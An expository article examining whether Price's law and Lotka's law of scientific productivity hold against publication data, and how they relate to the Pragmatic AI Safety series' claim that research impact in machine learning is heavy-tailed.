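# Price's law and heavy-tailed research productivity in AI safety field-building

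## What Price's law and Lotka's law say

Price's law and Lotka's law are two proposed descriptions of how unevenly authors in a scientific field contribute to its papers. Under Price's law, about √N of a field's N authors write half of its papers. Lotka's law gives the number of authors who write one paper, two papers, three and so on. Both laws are decades older than AI safety, the research field concerned with keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, but they bear on how to approach field-building there. Field-building is work that enlarges or improves a research field, such as recruiting, training, mentoring and funding, as distinct from doing the research. If 1% of researchers produce half of a field's results, a funder gains most by finding those few and removing obstacles to their work, whereas a programme that trains many competent people looks much better if it takes 25% of researchers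 to produce that half. The Pragmatic AI Safety series, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published in 2022, bases advice on the first possibility.

William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, counted the papers of staff at American national laboratories and found that some published orders of magnitude more than the average. The best-paid, however, earned at most about twice as much as their peers. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a chapter of the textbook *The Science of Science*, people often use Shockley's reasoning to justify very high salaries for top researchers.

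A distribution is heavy-tailed when a few very large values make up a large share of the total. Paper counts are heavy-tailed, unlike sprint times. The mathematician Paul Erdős wrote or co-wrote 1,475 papers, while a typical scientist today publishes about 2.5 a year. In the 100 metres at the 2016 Olympics, 0.08 seconds separated first and second place. Price's law and Lotka's law are both about productivity, which here means the number of papers a researcher writes. Impact is the effect of the work, which people usually measure by citations, an imperfect proxy. Productivity and impact often go together, but they can differ widely. *Productivity of a Scientist* gives the example of laboratory technicians in some fields who have their names on more than a hundred papers but rarely get credit for the ideas in them.

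### Lotka's law

In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka set out to learn what part people "of different calibre" play in the progress of science, and began with sheer volume. For *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity* (1926), he counted the entries under each name in two indexes. One was the 1907–1916 index of *Chemical Abstracts*, where he took the letters A and B, 6,891 chemists in all. The other belonged to a short history of physics by Felix Auerbach, which listed only outstanding contributions up to the year 1900 and named 1,325 people. When Lotka plotted the number of authors against the number of contributions, with both axes logarithmic, the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of about two. That line is the law:

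number of authors with x papers = C / x^α

Here C is a constant that depends on the size of the field, and the exponent α sets how fast the number of authors falls as the paper count rises. A larger α means less concentration. In the classic version α equals 2, so a quarter as many people write two papers as write one, and a ninth as many write three. Because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … sums to π²/6, authors with a single paper make up 6/π² of the total, or just under 61%.

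| Papers | Authors per 100 single-paper authors (α = 2) | Share of all authors (α = 2) | Lotka's chemists | Lotka's physicists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60.8% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 25 | 15.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 11 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 6 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

The fit is good, and Lotka found it remarkable that such different sources agreed. His fitted exponents were 1.888 for the chemists and 2.021 for the physicists. Later users let the exponent α vary from field to field. In *Lotka's law*, a definition written for the US standards institute NIST, Black (2004) leaves the exponent free and says it is "often nearly 2".

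Lotka estimated his slopes from only the first 30 points for the chemists and the first 17 for the physicists, because the numbers fluctuated too much beyond them. Bensman and Smolinsky (2017), in *Lotka's inverse square law of scientific productivity*, judged that such a severe cutoff violates the norms of modern statistical theory. A count from Lotka's table shows that it removed the 71 most prolific of the 6,891 chemists, about 1% of the sample. Price's law is about the top 83, the square root of 6,891, so the classic evidence for the inverse square law leaves out most of that group.

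### Price's law and the reasoning behind it

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science at Yale, proposed the square-root rule in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), a book of lectures that treated science itself as something to measure. His broader conclusion there, as *Lotka and the distribution of scientific productivity* (2017) summarises it, was that a small elite leads every scientific field and that many researchers who publish little trail behind. The rule puts a number on the elite:

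| Authors in the field (N) | Authors who write half the papers (√N) | As a share of all authors |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 10 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1% |

As the last column shows, a big field depends on a much smaller share of its members than a small one does. When a field grows a hundredfold, the group that writes half of its papers grows only tenfold.

In *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes* (1976), Price described his law as an assertion "on the basis of the Lotka distribution" that the top √N authors write at least half the papers, not as a separate discovery about data. The article also proposes a mechanism called cumulative advantage, in which early success brings resources and attention that make later success more likely. It is also known as the Matthew effect or preferential attachment. Price modelled it by giving each author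 an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Drawing red is a success, which adds another red ball to the urn and earns another draw. Drawing black ends the game. The chance of success is therefore 1/2 at the first draw, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and it keeps rising. Half of the authors survive one draw, a third survive two and a quarter survive three. If everyone starts with one paper and each success adds another, N/k authors end up with at least k papers.

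From there the square root follows in a few steps.

1. With N/k authors at or above k papers, the number with exactly k is N/k − N/(k+1), which equals N/(k(k+1)). For large k this is very nearly N/k², Lotka's law with α = 2.
2. Rank the authors from the top. The author in place r has about N/r papers, so the leader has N, the runner-up N/2, and the author in last place one.
3. The top r authors together have N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/r) papers, roughly N ln r, where ln is the natural logarithm. The whole field has roughly N ln N.
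4. The top r authors' share is therefore ln r / ln N. It reaches one half when ln r is half of ln N, which happens at r = √N. The author at that rank has √N papers.

With α = 2, each doubling in papers per author accounts for the same amount of output. Authors with 10 to 20 papers contribute as much in total as authors with 100 to 200, because there are ten times as many of them. Half of the output therefore comes from authors with more than √N papers, since √N is the midpoint of a logarithmic scale from 1 to N.

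Step 3 drops a small constant, and restoring it explains Price's "at least". The full sum gives the top √N authors 60% of the papers when N is 25, 56% when N is 100 and 53% when N is 10,000. Since the share is ln r / ln N, the top N^c authors write a fraction c of the papers for any c between 0 and 1, and Price's law is the case c = 1/2. *An exact calculation of Price's law for the law of Lotka* (Egghe, 1987) studies this general form. Price applied the same formula to journals. In 1966 the *Science Citation Index* covered 1,573 of some 26,000 scientific journals. If those were the most cited ones, the formula gives them 72% of all citations.

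### The author at the top

The derivation requires the most prolific author to have written as many papers as the field has authors. That is achievable in a field of 25 people, but a field of 10,000 would need someone with 10,000 papers. This is nearly seven times Erdős's total and well beyond the 3,904 papers by the entomologist T.D.A. Cockerell, which Price gave as the world record. Among Lotka's 6,891 chemists, the most prolific, Emil Abderhalden, had 346 papers and the next had 114. Abderhalden's total overstates his own output, because Lotka credited joint papers to the senior author and remarked that such totals were not the work of one person unassisted.

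The number of authors who produce half the output depends heavily on the cut-off, which is the largest number of papers any author has. Suppose that in a field of N = 10,000 authors the cut-off is 100 papers, or √N, instead of 10,000. (The arithmetic in this paragraph and the next is elementary and does not come from a published source.) If paper counts are treated as continuous, with N/x² authors at each count x, total output is N ln 100, half the total with the higher cut-off. The midpoint of the logarithmic scale from 1 to 100 is 10, so authors with more than 10 papers produce half of this output. There are N × (1/10 − 1/100) = 900 of them, compared with the 100 that Price's law predicts.

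Summing Lotka's law over whole numbers of papers lowers the estimate from 900 authors to about 750. If the hundred authors who would have exceeded the limit stay in the field with 100 papers each, the estimate is 500 to 600. All of these are several times Price's figure. For Lotka's chemists, the continuous calculation with the real maximum of 346 papers attributes half of the output to about 350 authors, while Price's law gives 83. The chemists in Lotka's table also averaged only 3.3 papers each, while the derivation requires a mean of about 9.4 in a field of that size.

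So a field can follow the inverse-square law closely across the range that includes nearly all its authors and still depart widely from Price's law. Price acknowledged that the most productive authors, in Lotka's data and elsewhere, become rarer faster than the inverse-square law predicts, and he suggested that a finite research lifetime might be one reason. He treated the urn model as the limiting case of a wider family of distributions. In the versions he thought realistic, the top author among a million would have 1,000 to 3,400 papers, compared with a million papers in the limiting case. At high paper counts, these versions have exponents between 2.7 and 3.

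### Whether one law implies the other

Earlier in 1976, Price had co-written an article on interpreting Lotka's law with Paul Allison, Belver Griffith, Michael Moravcsik and John Stewart. In *A General Theory*, Price added that the five had not realised at the time that the square-root rule has exactly the same mathematical basis as Bradford's law, which describes how papers on a subject scatter across journals. That basis is the limiting case, in which the leading author is enormously prolific. Lotka's law therefore yields Price's law only with an extra assumption about the most prolific authors.

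Glänzel and Schubert (1985) gave the square-root rule an exact formulation in *Price distribution. An exact formulation of Price's "square root law"*. Egghe and Rousseau (1986) characterised the distributions that satisfy Price's law. They found that Zipf's law, under which the item ranked r has a size proportional to 1/r, satisfies it only approximately, as does Mandelbrot's generalisation, which they treat as equivalent to Lotka's law. Egghe then derived the share of papers that the top authors write under Lotka's law and showed that it depends on the mean number of papers per author, which does not appear in Price's law.

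Price's law does not imply Lotka's law either. In a hypothetical field of 100 authors, ten write nine papers each and ninety write one each. The top ten have 90 of the 180 papers, so Price's law holds exactly. But nobody has two or three papers, so the field does not fit Lotka's curve.

### When the exponent is above 2

With α = 2 and no cut-off, mean output per author is infinite, which is why the answer hangs so heavily on the leader. Above 2 the mean is finite and the picture changes in kind. Treat paper counts as continuous again, starting at one paper and with no upper limit. The fraction of authors with at least x papers is x^−(α−1), and the share of all papers that those authors write is x^−(α−2). Eliminating x gives the share that the top fraction q of authors produces:

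share of output = q^((α−2)/(α−1))

Setting the share to one half and solving for q gives the following figures. These, too, are direct calculations and not published results.

| Rule | Share of authors who write half | In a field of 100 | In a field of 10,000 | In a field of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price's law | shrinks as N grows | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Lotka's law, α = 2.5 | 12.5% | about 13 | 1,250 | 125,000 |
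| Lotka's law, α = 2.7 | 18.6% | about 19 | about 1,860 | about 186,000 |
| Lotka's law, α = 3 | 25% | 25 | 2,500 | 250,000 |

The formula doesn't depend on the size of the field, so a fixed fraction of authors writes half of the papers whether the field has a thousand members or a million. The percentages are approximate because the formula treats the number of papers per author as continuous. Summing over whole numbers changes the 12.5% to about 14% and the 25% to about 32%. For exponents only slightly above 2, the formula also overstates concentration in any real field, because it includes extremely prolific authors who will be missing from a finite group.

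Output is still very uneven at these exponents. With α = 2.5, an eighth of the authors write as much as everyone else combined. The two laws are hard to tell apart in a small enough group. With 64 authors, for example, one eighth and the square root are both 8. The two predictions separate only in much larger fields, and by 10,000 authors they differ by a factor of more than twelve.

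## How the two laws fare against publication data

In every reported test of Price's law, the top √N authors wrote much less than half of the papers. Lotka's law fits better if its exponent can vary by field, but it predicts too many extremely prolific authors.

### Tests of Price's law

The data behind Lotka's law contradict Price's. Adding up Lotka's table shows that the top √N chemists, 83 people, wrote 18% of the papers, not the half that Price's law predicts. It took 604 chemists to produce half. Among the 1,325 physicists, the top 36 wrote 22%, and it took 179 to produce half. The physics list included only outstanding contributions, so restricting the count to important work doesn't make the law fit.

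Glänzel and Schubert formulated the square-root rule exactly and found no empirical support for it as a model of publication counts. They put the top √N authors' share of papers in Lotka's chemistry data at under 20%. They also mentioned several dozen other data sets, without giving details, and concluded that even the most productive authors do not write enough for Price's conjecture to hold.

Nicholls (1988), in *Price's square root law*, collected and analysed 50 data sets. The top √N authors again wrote well under half of the papers, and reaching half took many more than √N authors. Nicholls also cited earlier studies in which about 15% of authors wrote half of the papers. In a field of 1,000 people that would be 150 authors, whereas Price's law predicts 32.

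Real paper counts are therefore less concentrated than Price's law predicts. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Price's law* still incorrectly described the actual distribution as "more skewed than Price's law predicted", with a much smaller proportion of researchers producing a much larger share of papers. The article cites Nicholls's study, which found the opposite.

Larger and more recent counts agree with Nicholls. Kwiek and Roszka (2024), in *Top Research Performance Over Three Decades*, studied 152,043 Polish scientists and their 587,558 articles from 1992 to 2021. They ranked scientists within each discipline and six-year period, and adjusted for journal prestige. The top 1% accounted for about 10% of national output and the top 10% for almost half. They also cite a Norwegian study by Kyvik (1989) and an Italian one by Abramo and colleagues (2009), which appear in the table below.

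| Population | Group | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| Lotka's chemists | top 1.2% (√N) | 18% |
| Lotka's chemists | top 8.8% | 50% |
| Lotka's physicists | top 2.7% (√N) | 22% |
| Lotka's physicists | top 13.5% | 50% |
| Polish scientists | top 1% | about 10% |
| Polish scientists | top 10% | almost 50% |
| Italian scientists | top 12% | 35% |
| Norwegian scientists | top 20% | about 50% |

Under Price's law, a tenth of authors write half of the papers only in a field of 100 people. The law implies that this fraction shrinks as a field grows, whereas under Lotka's law with an exponent above 2 it stays the same. Poland also offers a test of these predictions, because its science expanded hugely over the three decades. The top tenth's share stayed close to half throughout. *Top performers and top journals* (2026) likewise reports stable concentration in Poland, although the top tenth's share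 ranges from about a third to more than half, depending on the discipline and the period.

### Fitted exponents

Nicholls found that Lotka's law fits well when α is free to vary. Three studies of business and economics journals found the same: *Patterns of Productivity in the Finance Literature* (Chung and Cox, 1990), *Patterns of Research Output and Author Concentration in the Economics Literature* (Cox and Chung, 1991), and *Patterns of Research Output in the Accounting Literature* (Chung, Pak and Cox).

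| Literature | Fitted α | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sciences and humanities | about 2.5 | Nicholls |
| Social sciences | about 3 | Nicholls |
| Finance, many journals together | 2 | Chung and Cox |
| Finance, single journals | 1.95 to 3.26 | Chung and Cox |
| Economics, many journals together | 1.84 | Cox and Chung |
| Economics, single journals | 2.04 to 3.11 | Cox and Chung |
| Accounting | 1.872 | Chung and colleagues |

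Some fields lie outside even this range. *Testing Lotka's Law and Pattern of Author Productivity in the Scholarly Publications* (2021) cites a 1974 study by Schorr, who rejected the inverse-square law for library science and proposed an inverse fourth power instead. Price's law can also fail when the exponent is 2 or a little less, as it did for Lotka's chemists, who fell far short of it.

In some of Nicholls's data sets, authors with a single paper wrote more than half of all papers. This is compatible with a heavy-tailed distribution, since it follows from Lotka's formula when α is near 3. At α = 3, two-paper authors are an eighth as numerous as single-paper authors and, at two papers each, write a quarter as many papers. Three-paper authors are a twenty-seventh as numerous and write a ninth as many. Total output is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = 1.64 times the output of the single-paper authors,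 whose share is therefore 1/1.64, or 61%.

In general, with no cut-off, the single-paper authors' share of all papers is:

1 / (1 + 1/2^(α−1) + 1/3^(α−1) + …)

| Exponent | Single-paper authors as a share of authors | Their share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 75% | 38% |
| 3 | 83% | 61% |

The share of papers written by single-paper authors passes one half at an exponent of about 2.73. Above that, people with two or more papers together write less than half of the literature, so any group that accounts for half of it has to include people who have published once. Among Lotka's chemists, single-paper authors wrote only 17% of the papers.

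### Tests of Lotka's law

Lotka's own evidence was weaker than his straight-line fit suggests. According to Bensman and Smolinsky, dropping the most prolific authors from the fit removed nearly 17% of the chemists' papers and 13% of the physicists'. They also criticised the use of a straight-line fit on logarithmic axes. The line accounts for 99% of the variation in the truncated data for the chemists and 98% for the physicists, but Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2009), whose work on power laws Bensman and Smolinsky rely on, regard a good straight-line fit as unreliable evidence of a power law.

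Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, refitted the chemistry data without dropping anyone. The estimate of α ranged from 1.81 to 1.97 depending on the method. Smolinsky then compared the pure power law with a version in which the number of authors falls faster at high counts:

number of authors with x papers = C × e^(−0.0173x) / x^1.815

The exponential factor hardly matters for authors with a few papers, but it halves the expected number of authors with 40 papers and removes more than four-fifths of those with 100. This decline is gradual, whereas "cut-off" elsewhere means a fixed maximum. The version with the exponential factor fits significantly better, with a test statistic of 117.8 against a threshold of 6.64 at the 1% significance level. However, Smolinsky warned that small differences between distributions produce large statistics in a sample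 of this size. The largest gap between each model's cumulative curve and the data was also among authors with one paper rather than among prolific authors.

Still, the two versions make different predictions about the most prolific authors. With Smolinsky's fitted values, the pure power law predicts about 49 chemists with more than 100 papers, and the version with the exponential factor predicts about 5. Lotka's table has 4. (The predictions are calculated directly from the published parameters.) Lotka's inverse-square law also predicts too many prolific chemists, about 137 with more than 30 papers, when his table has 71. Lotka himself remarked the opposite, that there were somewhat more very productive people than his law predicts.

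The Polish figures show the same weakness. Under a pure power law with an exponent above 2, inequality is much the same at every level. If the top tenth of authors write half of the papers, the top tenth of that group should write about half of those, or 25% of the total. In Kwiek and Roszka's data, this top 1% accounts for about 10%, so elite Polish scientists are much more equal among themselves than they would be under a power law. The data's adjustment for journal prestige and short periods may explain part of the gap.

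Distributions with thinner tails also fit well. *Limit Shape of the Generalized Inverse Gaussian-Poisson Distribution* (2023) revisits a model that Sichel had fitted to Lotka's data on chemists. In this model, the number of authors eventually falls faster than a power law as the number of papers per author rises. Sichel's goodness-of-fit test gave a p-value of 91.8%, so it detected no mismatch.

The main rival is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the paper count follows a bell curve. Shockley found this shape in 1957 among 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory, and attributed it to several factors that multiply together to determine a person's output. *Publish or perish*, an analysis of more than three million authors in the INSPEC database from 1969 to 2004, finds that a lognormal describes the full distribution well. It also warns that people can mistake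 a lognormal for a power law. Two power laws joined together also fit the same data very well.

Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, found a lognormal distribution of productivity among 26,876 holders of a competitive Brazilian research fellowship, who had listed more than 2.4 million articles. Everyone in the sample had at least ten papers and at least ten years between the first and the last, so the result covers the productive end of the distribution, where Lotka's law is weakest, but not the single-paper authors who make up most of a field.

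Lotka's law describes reasonably well how many people publish a little and how many publish more, but it poorly predicts how much the few most prolific people produce.

### How the method of counting changes the result

Short time windows explain some of the shortage of extremely prolific authors. In *Who is the best connected scientist?*, the physicist Mark Newman counted papers over five years and attributed the exponential decline at high counts to that limit, since nobody can publish a huge number of papers in that time. Lotka's chemistry index covered ten years. Longer windows probably reveal more concentration, because Frota and colleagues found that among researchers who started at about the same time, inequality in paper counts rises steadily as their careers progress. A count of young researchers in a young field would miss most of that increase.

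Errors in identifying authors have the opposite effect. If a database merges several people who share a name, they appear as one very productive author. Newman suspected that the heavy tail in MEDLINE, a biomedical database, might be an artifact of common names, although this would not explain why the tail seemed to follow a power law.

Studies differ in how they credit co-authored papers. Lotka credited only the senior author, whereas many modern counts give every author a full paper. Newman noted that a few large collaborations can then distort the tail, because every member gets credit for perhaps a hundred papers. Output is still uneven when co-authors split the credit. In *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time* (2009), authors' shares of papers in six journals follow a roughly lognormal distribution, with a heavy tail above a certain point.

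Authors can also reach very high counts by being credited on papers to which they contributed little. *Some Study Authors "Unfeasibly Prolific"*, by the journalist Kerry Grens, describes an analysis of the medical literature in which Elizabeth Wager and colleagues found some authors with at least 25 papers a year. Wager's group regarded such rates as a possible sign of inappropriate authorship.

The exponent also depends on how broadly the field is defined. In economics, every single-journal exponent was higher than the exponent for all the journals combined. In finance, most of the range of single-journal exponents was above the combined figure. This is probably because prolific authors publish in several journals. Someone with twelve papers in six journals may look like a two-paper author in each, so a narrow count understates concentration.

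Price's law has a more basic problem, because it cannot in general hold both for a field and for its parts. The blog post *Price's law is not intensive* (2021) makes this point. Suppose 100 separate fields have 100 authors each and the same pattern of output, with ten people in each field writing half of its papers. Price's law holds in every field. If the fields are merged, 1,000 of the 10,000 authors write half of the papers, but the law predicts 100. The law's prediction for AI safety therefore depends on whether one treats AI safety or all of machine learning as the field.

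AI-assisted writing makes paper counts even harder to interpret. In Shockley's account, output is the product of several factors, including writing up the results, and language models can now do much of that writing. If they doubled everyone's output, each author's share of the field's papers would stay the same. Concentration would rise if they mainly helped people with a backlog of unpublished results, and fall if they mainly helped people who had found writing the hardest part. Either change could happen without any change in who makes the discoveries. If a conference responded by limiting submissions per author, the limit alone would make the counts look more equal.

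## The long-tail claim in the Pragmatic AI Safety series

Hendrycks was finishing a PhD in computer science at UC Berkeley when he and Woodside wrote the Pragmatic AI Safety series in 2022. A year later both were at the Center for AI Safety, where they wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) with Mantas Mazeika. The series proposes a style of safety research that large numbers of ordinary machine learning researchers could take up. These researchers would break long-term goals into small problems with measurable progress, and avoid making AI systems more generally capable as a side effect. Hendrycks and Woodside also want more attention to incentives and safety culture, and they present their approach as a complement to existing ones.

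The claim about long tails comes in the second post, a guide to the machine learning field for people concerned with AI safety. Hendrycks and Woodside write that the most impactful researchers account for the vast majority of a field's impact, and that most others have very little, even if they are smart and publish. In their summary, they call research impact "power-law distributed". Lotka's law is a power law, but neither it nor Price's law appears by name in any of the five posts or in the main text of the series' supplement, *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, by Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022). Hendrycks and Woodside support their claim with citation counts, so the failure of Price's law on paper counts doesn't refute it.

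### The citation figures and the square-root rule

Hendrycks and Woodside took their data from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and warn that the figures are approximate. They looked at 12 conferences because machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences rather than in journals. One count covers the 5,155 papers from 2016. The other covers the 26,381 people who were first author, normally the person who led the work, of at least one paper at these conferences between 2016 and 2020. It includes only citations to those first-author papers.

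The table compares the reported shares with a simple rule under which the item ranked r gets 1/r as many citations as the leader. This is the pattern from which Price's square root follows. (The predictions, like the other calculations from the series' figures below, do not come from a published source.)

| Group | Papers: reported | Papers: 1/r rule | Researchers: reported | Researchers: 1/r rule |
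|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top one | 11.6% | 11% | 3.5% | 9% |
| Top 0.1% | 30.4% | 25% | 13.6% | 36% |
| Top 1% | 52.7% | 50% | 35.5% | 57% |

Price's law is close to the reported figures for papers. It predicts that about 72 papers, the square root of 5,155, have half of the citations, and the top 52 have more than half. The law is further off for the less-cited half of the papers, predicting that they have about 8% of citations when the reported figure is 2.8%.

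One paper has a large effect on this result. The series identifies the top paper of 2016 as the one that introduced Adam, a popular algorithm for training neural networks. The paper appeared at a conference in 2015, so the data may have the wrong year. Without that paper, the top 1% would have a little under half of the remaining citations, and the top 72 would have roughly half.

The square-root rule fails for researchers. The square root of 26,381 is about 162, or 0.6% of the group. The top 162 researchers must have at least 26% of the citations but less than 35.5%, which is the share of the top 264. The lower bound holds because the top 26 have 13.6%, and the next 136 must average more than the whole group ranked 27 to 264. By the same reasoning, at least 420 researchers are needed to reach half of the citations.

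Price's law is about the number of papers per author, so neither result tests it. The series reports that paper counts in its data vary by less than two orders of magnitude, far too little to explain the gap in citations. Citations in this data are also much more concentrated than papers are in most of the counts above. For example, the top 1% of Polish scientists wrote about 10% of their country's output, while the top 1% in the series' data received 35.5% of citations.

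Whole conferences show the same gap between output and influence. *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) analyzes seven AI and language-processing conferences over ten years and finds that citation impact did not grow in proportion to the number of accepted papers at any of them.

The figures for researchers are not enough to confirm the series' summary, which describes the distribution as a power law. A lognormal curve fitted to the top 1%'s reported share of 35.5% gives the top 0.1% about 13% and the top researcher about 2%. A power law fitted in the same way gives 18% and 3.6%. The reported share is 13.6% for the top 0.1%, which is closer to the lognormal, and 3.5% for the top researcher, which is closer to the power law. Most of the series' argument depends only on the distribution being heavy-tailed, which it is in either case.

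Some of the series' more dramatic comparisons are less reliable. Hendrycks and Woodside report a gap of six orders of magnitude between the 1,243 people with a single citation and the top researcher, Kaiming He, who led the work on ResNet, a network design that transformed image recognition. That gap implies about a million citations for He. If these were 3.5% of the total, the average researcher in the data would have more than 1,000, which is implausible for papers at most six years old. A gap of five orders of magnitude seems more likely.

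Another comparison uses "highly influential" citations, Semantic Scholar's count of citations that go beyond a passing mention, for instance by using a paper's method. A typical PhD student who has published has about one, and Kaiming He has about 30,000. Part of that gap is due to seniority. But even among students graduating from top universities, the series describes a range from a handful to 1,000, a difference of a hundredfold or more between people who passed the same demanding admissions process.

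### Citations as a proxy for impact

Hendrycks and Woodside defend citations as the best available measure that works for thousands of researchers who don't know each other. They acknowledge that citations miss mentoring and good talks, and that someone can collect many citations by being one of several dozen authors on a paper about widely used software. Counting only first-author papers fixes that last problem but removes most of the credit for senior researchers, who tend to supervise projects and be listed last.

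Citations also depend on the size of the subfield. In the series' data, the main language-processing conference received about a fifth as many citations as the main computer vision conference, and the main robotics conference received slightly more than half as many as the language one. The robotics conference published as many papers as the vision conference, so a robotics researcher could do work as good as a vision researcher's and receive about a tenth of the citations. Subfield size can't explain the whole tail, because Hendrycks and Woodside found a similar skew within the vision conference alone.

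The figures also describe machine learning in general, and the series offers no separate distribution for safety research. Hendrycks counted about 2% of papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences, as safety-related. The fifth post in the series, *Open problems in AI X-Risk* (Woodside and Hendrycks, 2022), gives a reason to doubt that citations would rank safety work well. Woodside and Hendrycks rate problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. They give their top rating for importance to both anomaly detection (spotting inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system was trained on) and adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes). They report that the most-cited paper on anomaly detection had somewhat more than 1,000 citations, while one on adversarial robustness had more than 10,000, and they treat this gap as a sign of how crowded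 each area is. A researcher who deliberately picked the more neglected problem would therefore look less impactful on a citation count.

A further difficulty is that impact on safety can be negative. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that greater general capability can help or harm safety, and that safety researchers should therefore measure whether their methods improve safety by more than general progress would have. ResNet and Adam, the work behind the series' most striking examples, were advances in general capability. Their citation counts are evidence of enormous influence on machine learning, but not of whether they made AI safer.

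The evidence for a heavy tail in influence on machine learning is good. Extending the claim to safety impact is a reasonable inference by analogy, since the processes that produce the tail probably operate in safety research too, but nobody can determine from these figures how heavy the tail in safety impact is.

### Why impact might be heavy-tailed

The series' fourth post explains how very large impacts arise, beginning with factors that multiply. When the influences on a researcher's output multiply, a small advantage in each becomes a large advantage overall. A value near zero in any one of them also brings output close to zero, so someone with excellent judgement but no time to do research produces nothing. If several independent influences were added instead, output would tend towards a bell curve and nobody would be far above average.

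Shockley had worked through an example in 1957. He listed eight things a scientist must do to publish a paper, including thinking of a good problem, recognising a worthwhile result, knowing when to stop and write it up, responding to criticism, and persisting with revisions. A scientist who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight will publish 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much. If the two differ on only four, the ratio falls to about five.

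Hendrycks and Woodside's list also has eight entries: time, drive, computing hardware, collaborators, the efficiency of those collaborators, research taste, cognitive ability, and creativity. A researcher would need to be about 3.6 times better off on every one to produce the 30,000-fold gap between a typical PhD student and He. The more ordinary spread requires much smaller differences, since the lognormal curve that fits the top 1% of researchers corresponds to eight independent factors that each typically vary by a factor of about two in either direction.

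Three of the eight factors (hardware, collaborators and the collaborators' efficiency) depend on a researcher's circumstances. In the 26-fold example, they account for a factor of 3.4, and the other five for a factor of 7.6. Time also depends partly on circumstances, since teaching and grant applications reduce it. So even if the multiplicative account is right, a heavy tail in impact doesn't imply an equally heavy tail in ability.

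The fourth post's other main explanation is cumulative advantage. In machine learning, Hendrycks and Woodside write, a graduate student with one successful paper is more likely to get good advisers, fellowships, computing power and strong collaborators, and the paper's position in search results brings it more citations. If the student then gets a job at a leading institution, better students and more funding follow.

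In Price's urn model, all authors start equal and their output still ends up following an inverse-square law, so this process could produce a heavy tail without any differences in ability. Multiplying many independent factors leads to a lognormal distribution, while the limiting case of Price's model leads to a power law, and the two have similar-looking tails. If the data fit both curves equally well, they can't show which process is at work, and both are likely involved.

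The post also recommends working at the "edge of chaos", on problems that are neither settled nor hopelessly vague. One example is designing a metric for something nobody has measured yet, because a good metric lets many other people make progress. This advice suggests where to look for large effects but doesn't predict how impact will be distributed.

### Ability, luck and resources

Hendrycks and Woodside accept that some researchers get lucky with one great paper, but argue that luck can't explain everything. As evidence, they looked at researchers whose first first-author paper at one of the conferences appeared in 2015, so that everyone had similar seniority. The logarithm of each researcher's citations for first-author papers from 2016–2017 had a correlation of 0.55 with the same measure for papers from 2018–2020.

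Squaring 0.55 gives 0.30, so early results account for about 30% of the variation in later ones on the logarithmic scale. Among people with the same early record, the spread in later results is still 84% as wide as in the whole group. If both sets of results follow bell curves on the logarithmic scale, a researcher in the top 1% early on would typically land near the edge of the top 10% later.

The 30% can't be attributed to ability alone, because cumulative advantage would also make early success predict later success. So would staying in the same subfield, since a vision researcher draws on a larger pool of citations in both periods. However, each period includes only a few papers per person, so chance variation in their reception lowers the correlation, and lasting differences between researchers could be larger than 0.55 suggests.

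The series gives reasons for caution about track records. Hendrycks and Woodside write that many professors were fairly competent and unusually lucky, and that their appointment then made further success inevitable. They say that judging research ability requires dividing a person's achievements by the resources available. They do not adjust the citation figures they present in this way, but still refer to "the vast differences in ability" between researchers when drawing conclusions from those figures.

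Chance also affects which papers conferences accept. In 2014, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same tenth of submissions. Each committee rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 77.5% for purely random decisions, according to the series. An early acceptance or rejection can thus depend heavily on who reviews the paper, and cumulative advantage can then magnify the effect.

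Another caveat is that research ability may not transfer between paradigms. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, displaced most earlier machine learning methods during the 2010s. According to Hendrycks and Woodside, most researchers switched to it, but most of the former leaders are no longer outstanding. Their strengths were in mathematics, optimisation and statistics, while success in deep learning depends on rapid experiments and intuition about what will work. Some senior computer vision researchers, such as Jitendra Malik and Trevor Darrell, are still outstanding, which Hendrycks and Woodside attribute to skills that happened to suit the new methods. If they are right, much of what looks like general research ability is specific to one kind of research.

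*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) examines the same upheaval, starting from AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. It finds that rigid attachment to an old niche can limit a researcher's later influence, while researchers who balance persistence with adaptation do better. This finding supports the series' warning that past eminence may not last, but the paper puts more weight on the choice to adapt and takes a less pessimistic view of whether skills can transfer.

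The most direct attempt to separate luck from lasting differences is a 2016 study in *Science* by Roberta Sinatra, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues. They found that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to be the first, the last or any other in the sequence of that person's publications. They explained this with a multiplicative model:

impact of a paper = Q × p

Here p is the luck of the individual paper, drawn each time from the same distribution for everyone, and Q is specific to the scientist and stays stable over a career. A scientist with twice the Q can expect twice the citations from an equally lucky paper. Stable differences between scientists exist, as Hendrycks and Woodside believe, but a single hit is weak evidence of a high Q because it may be due more to p.

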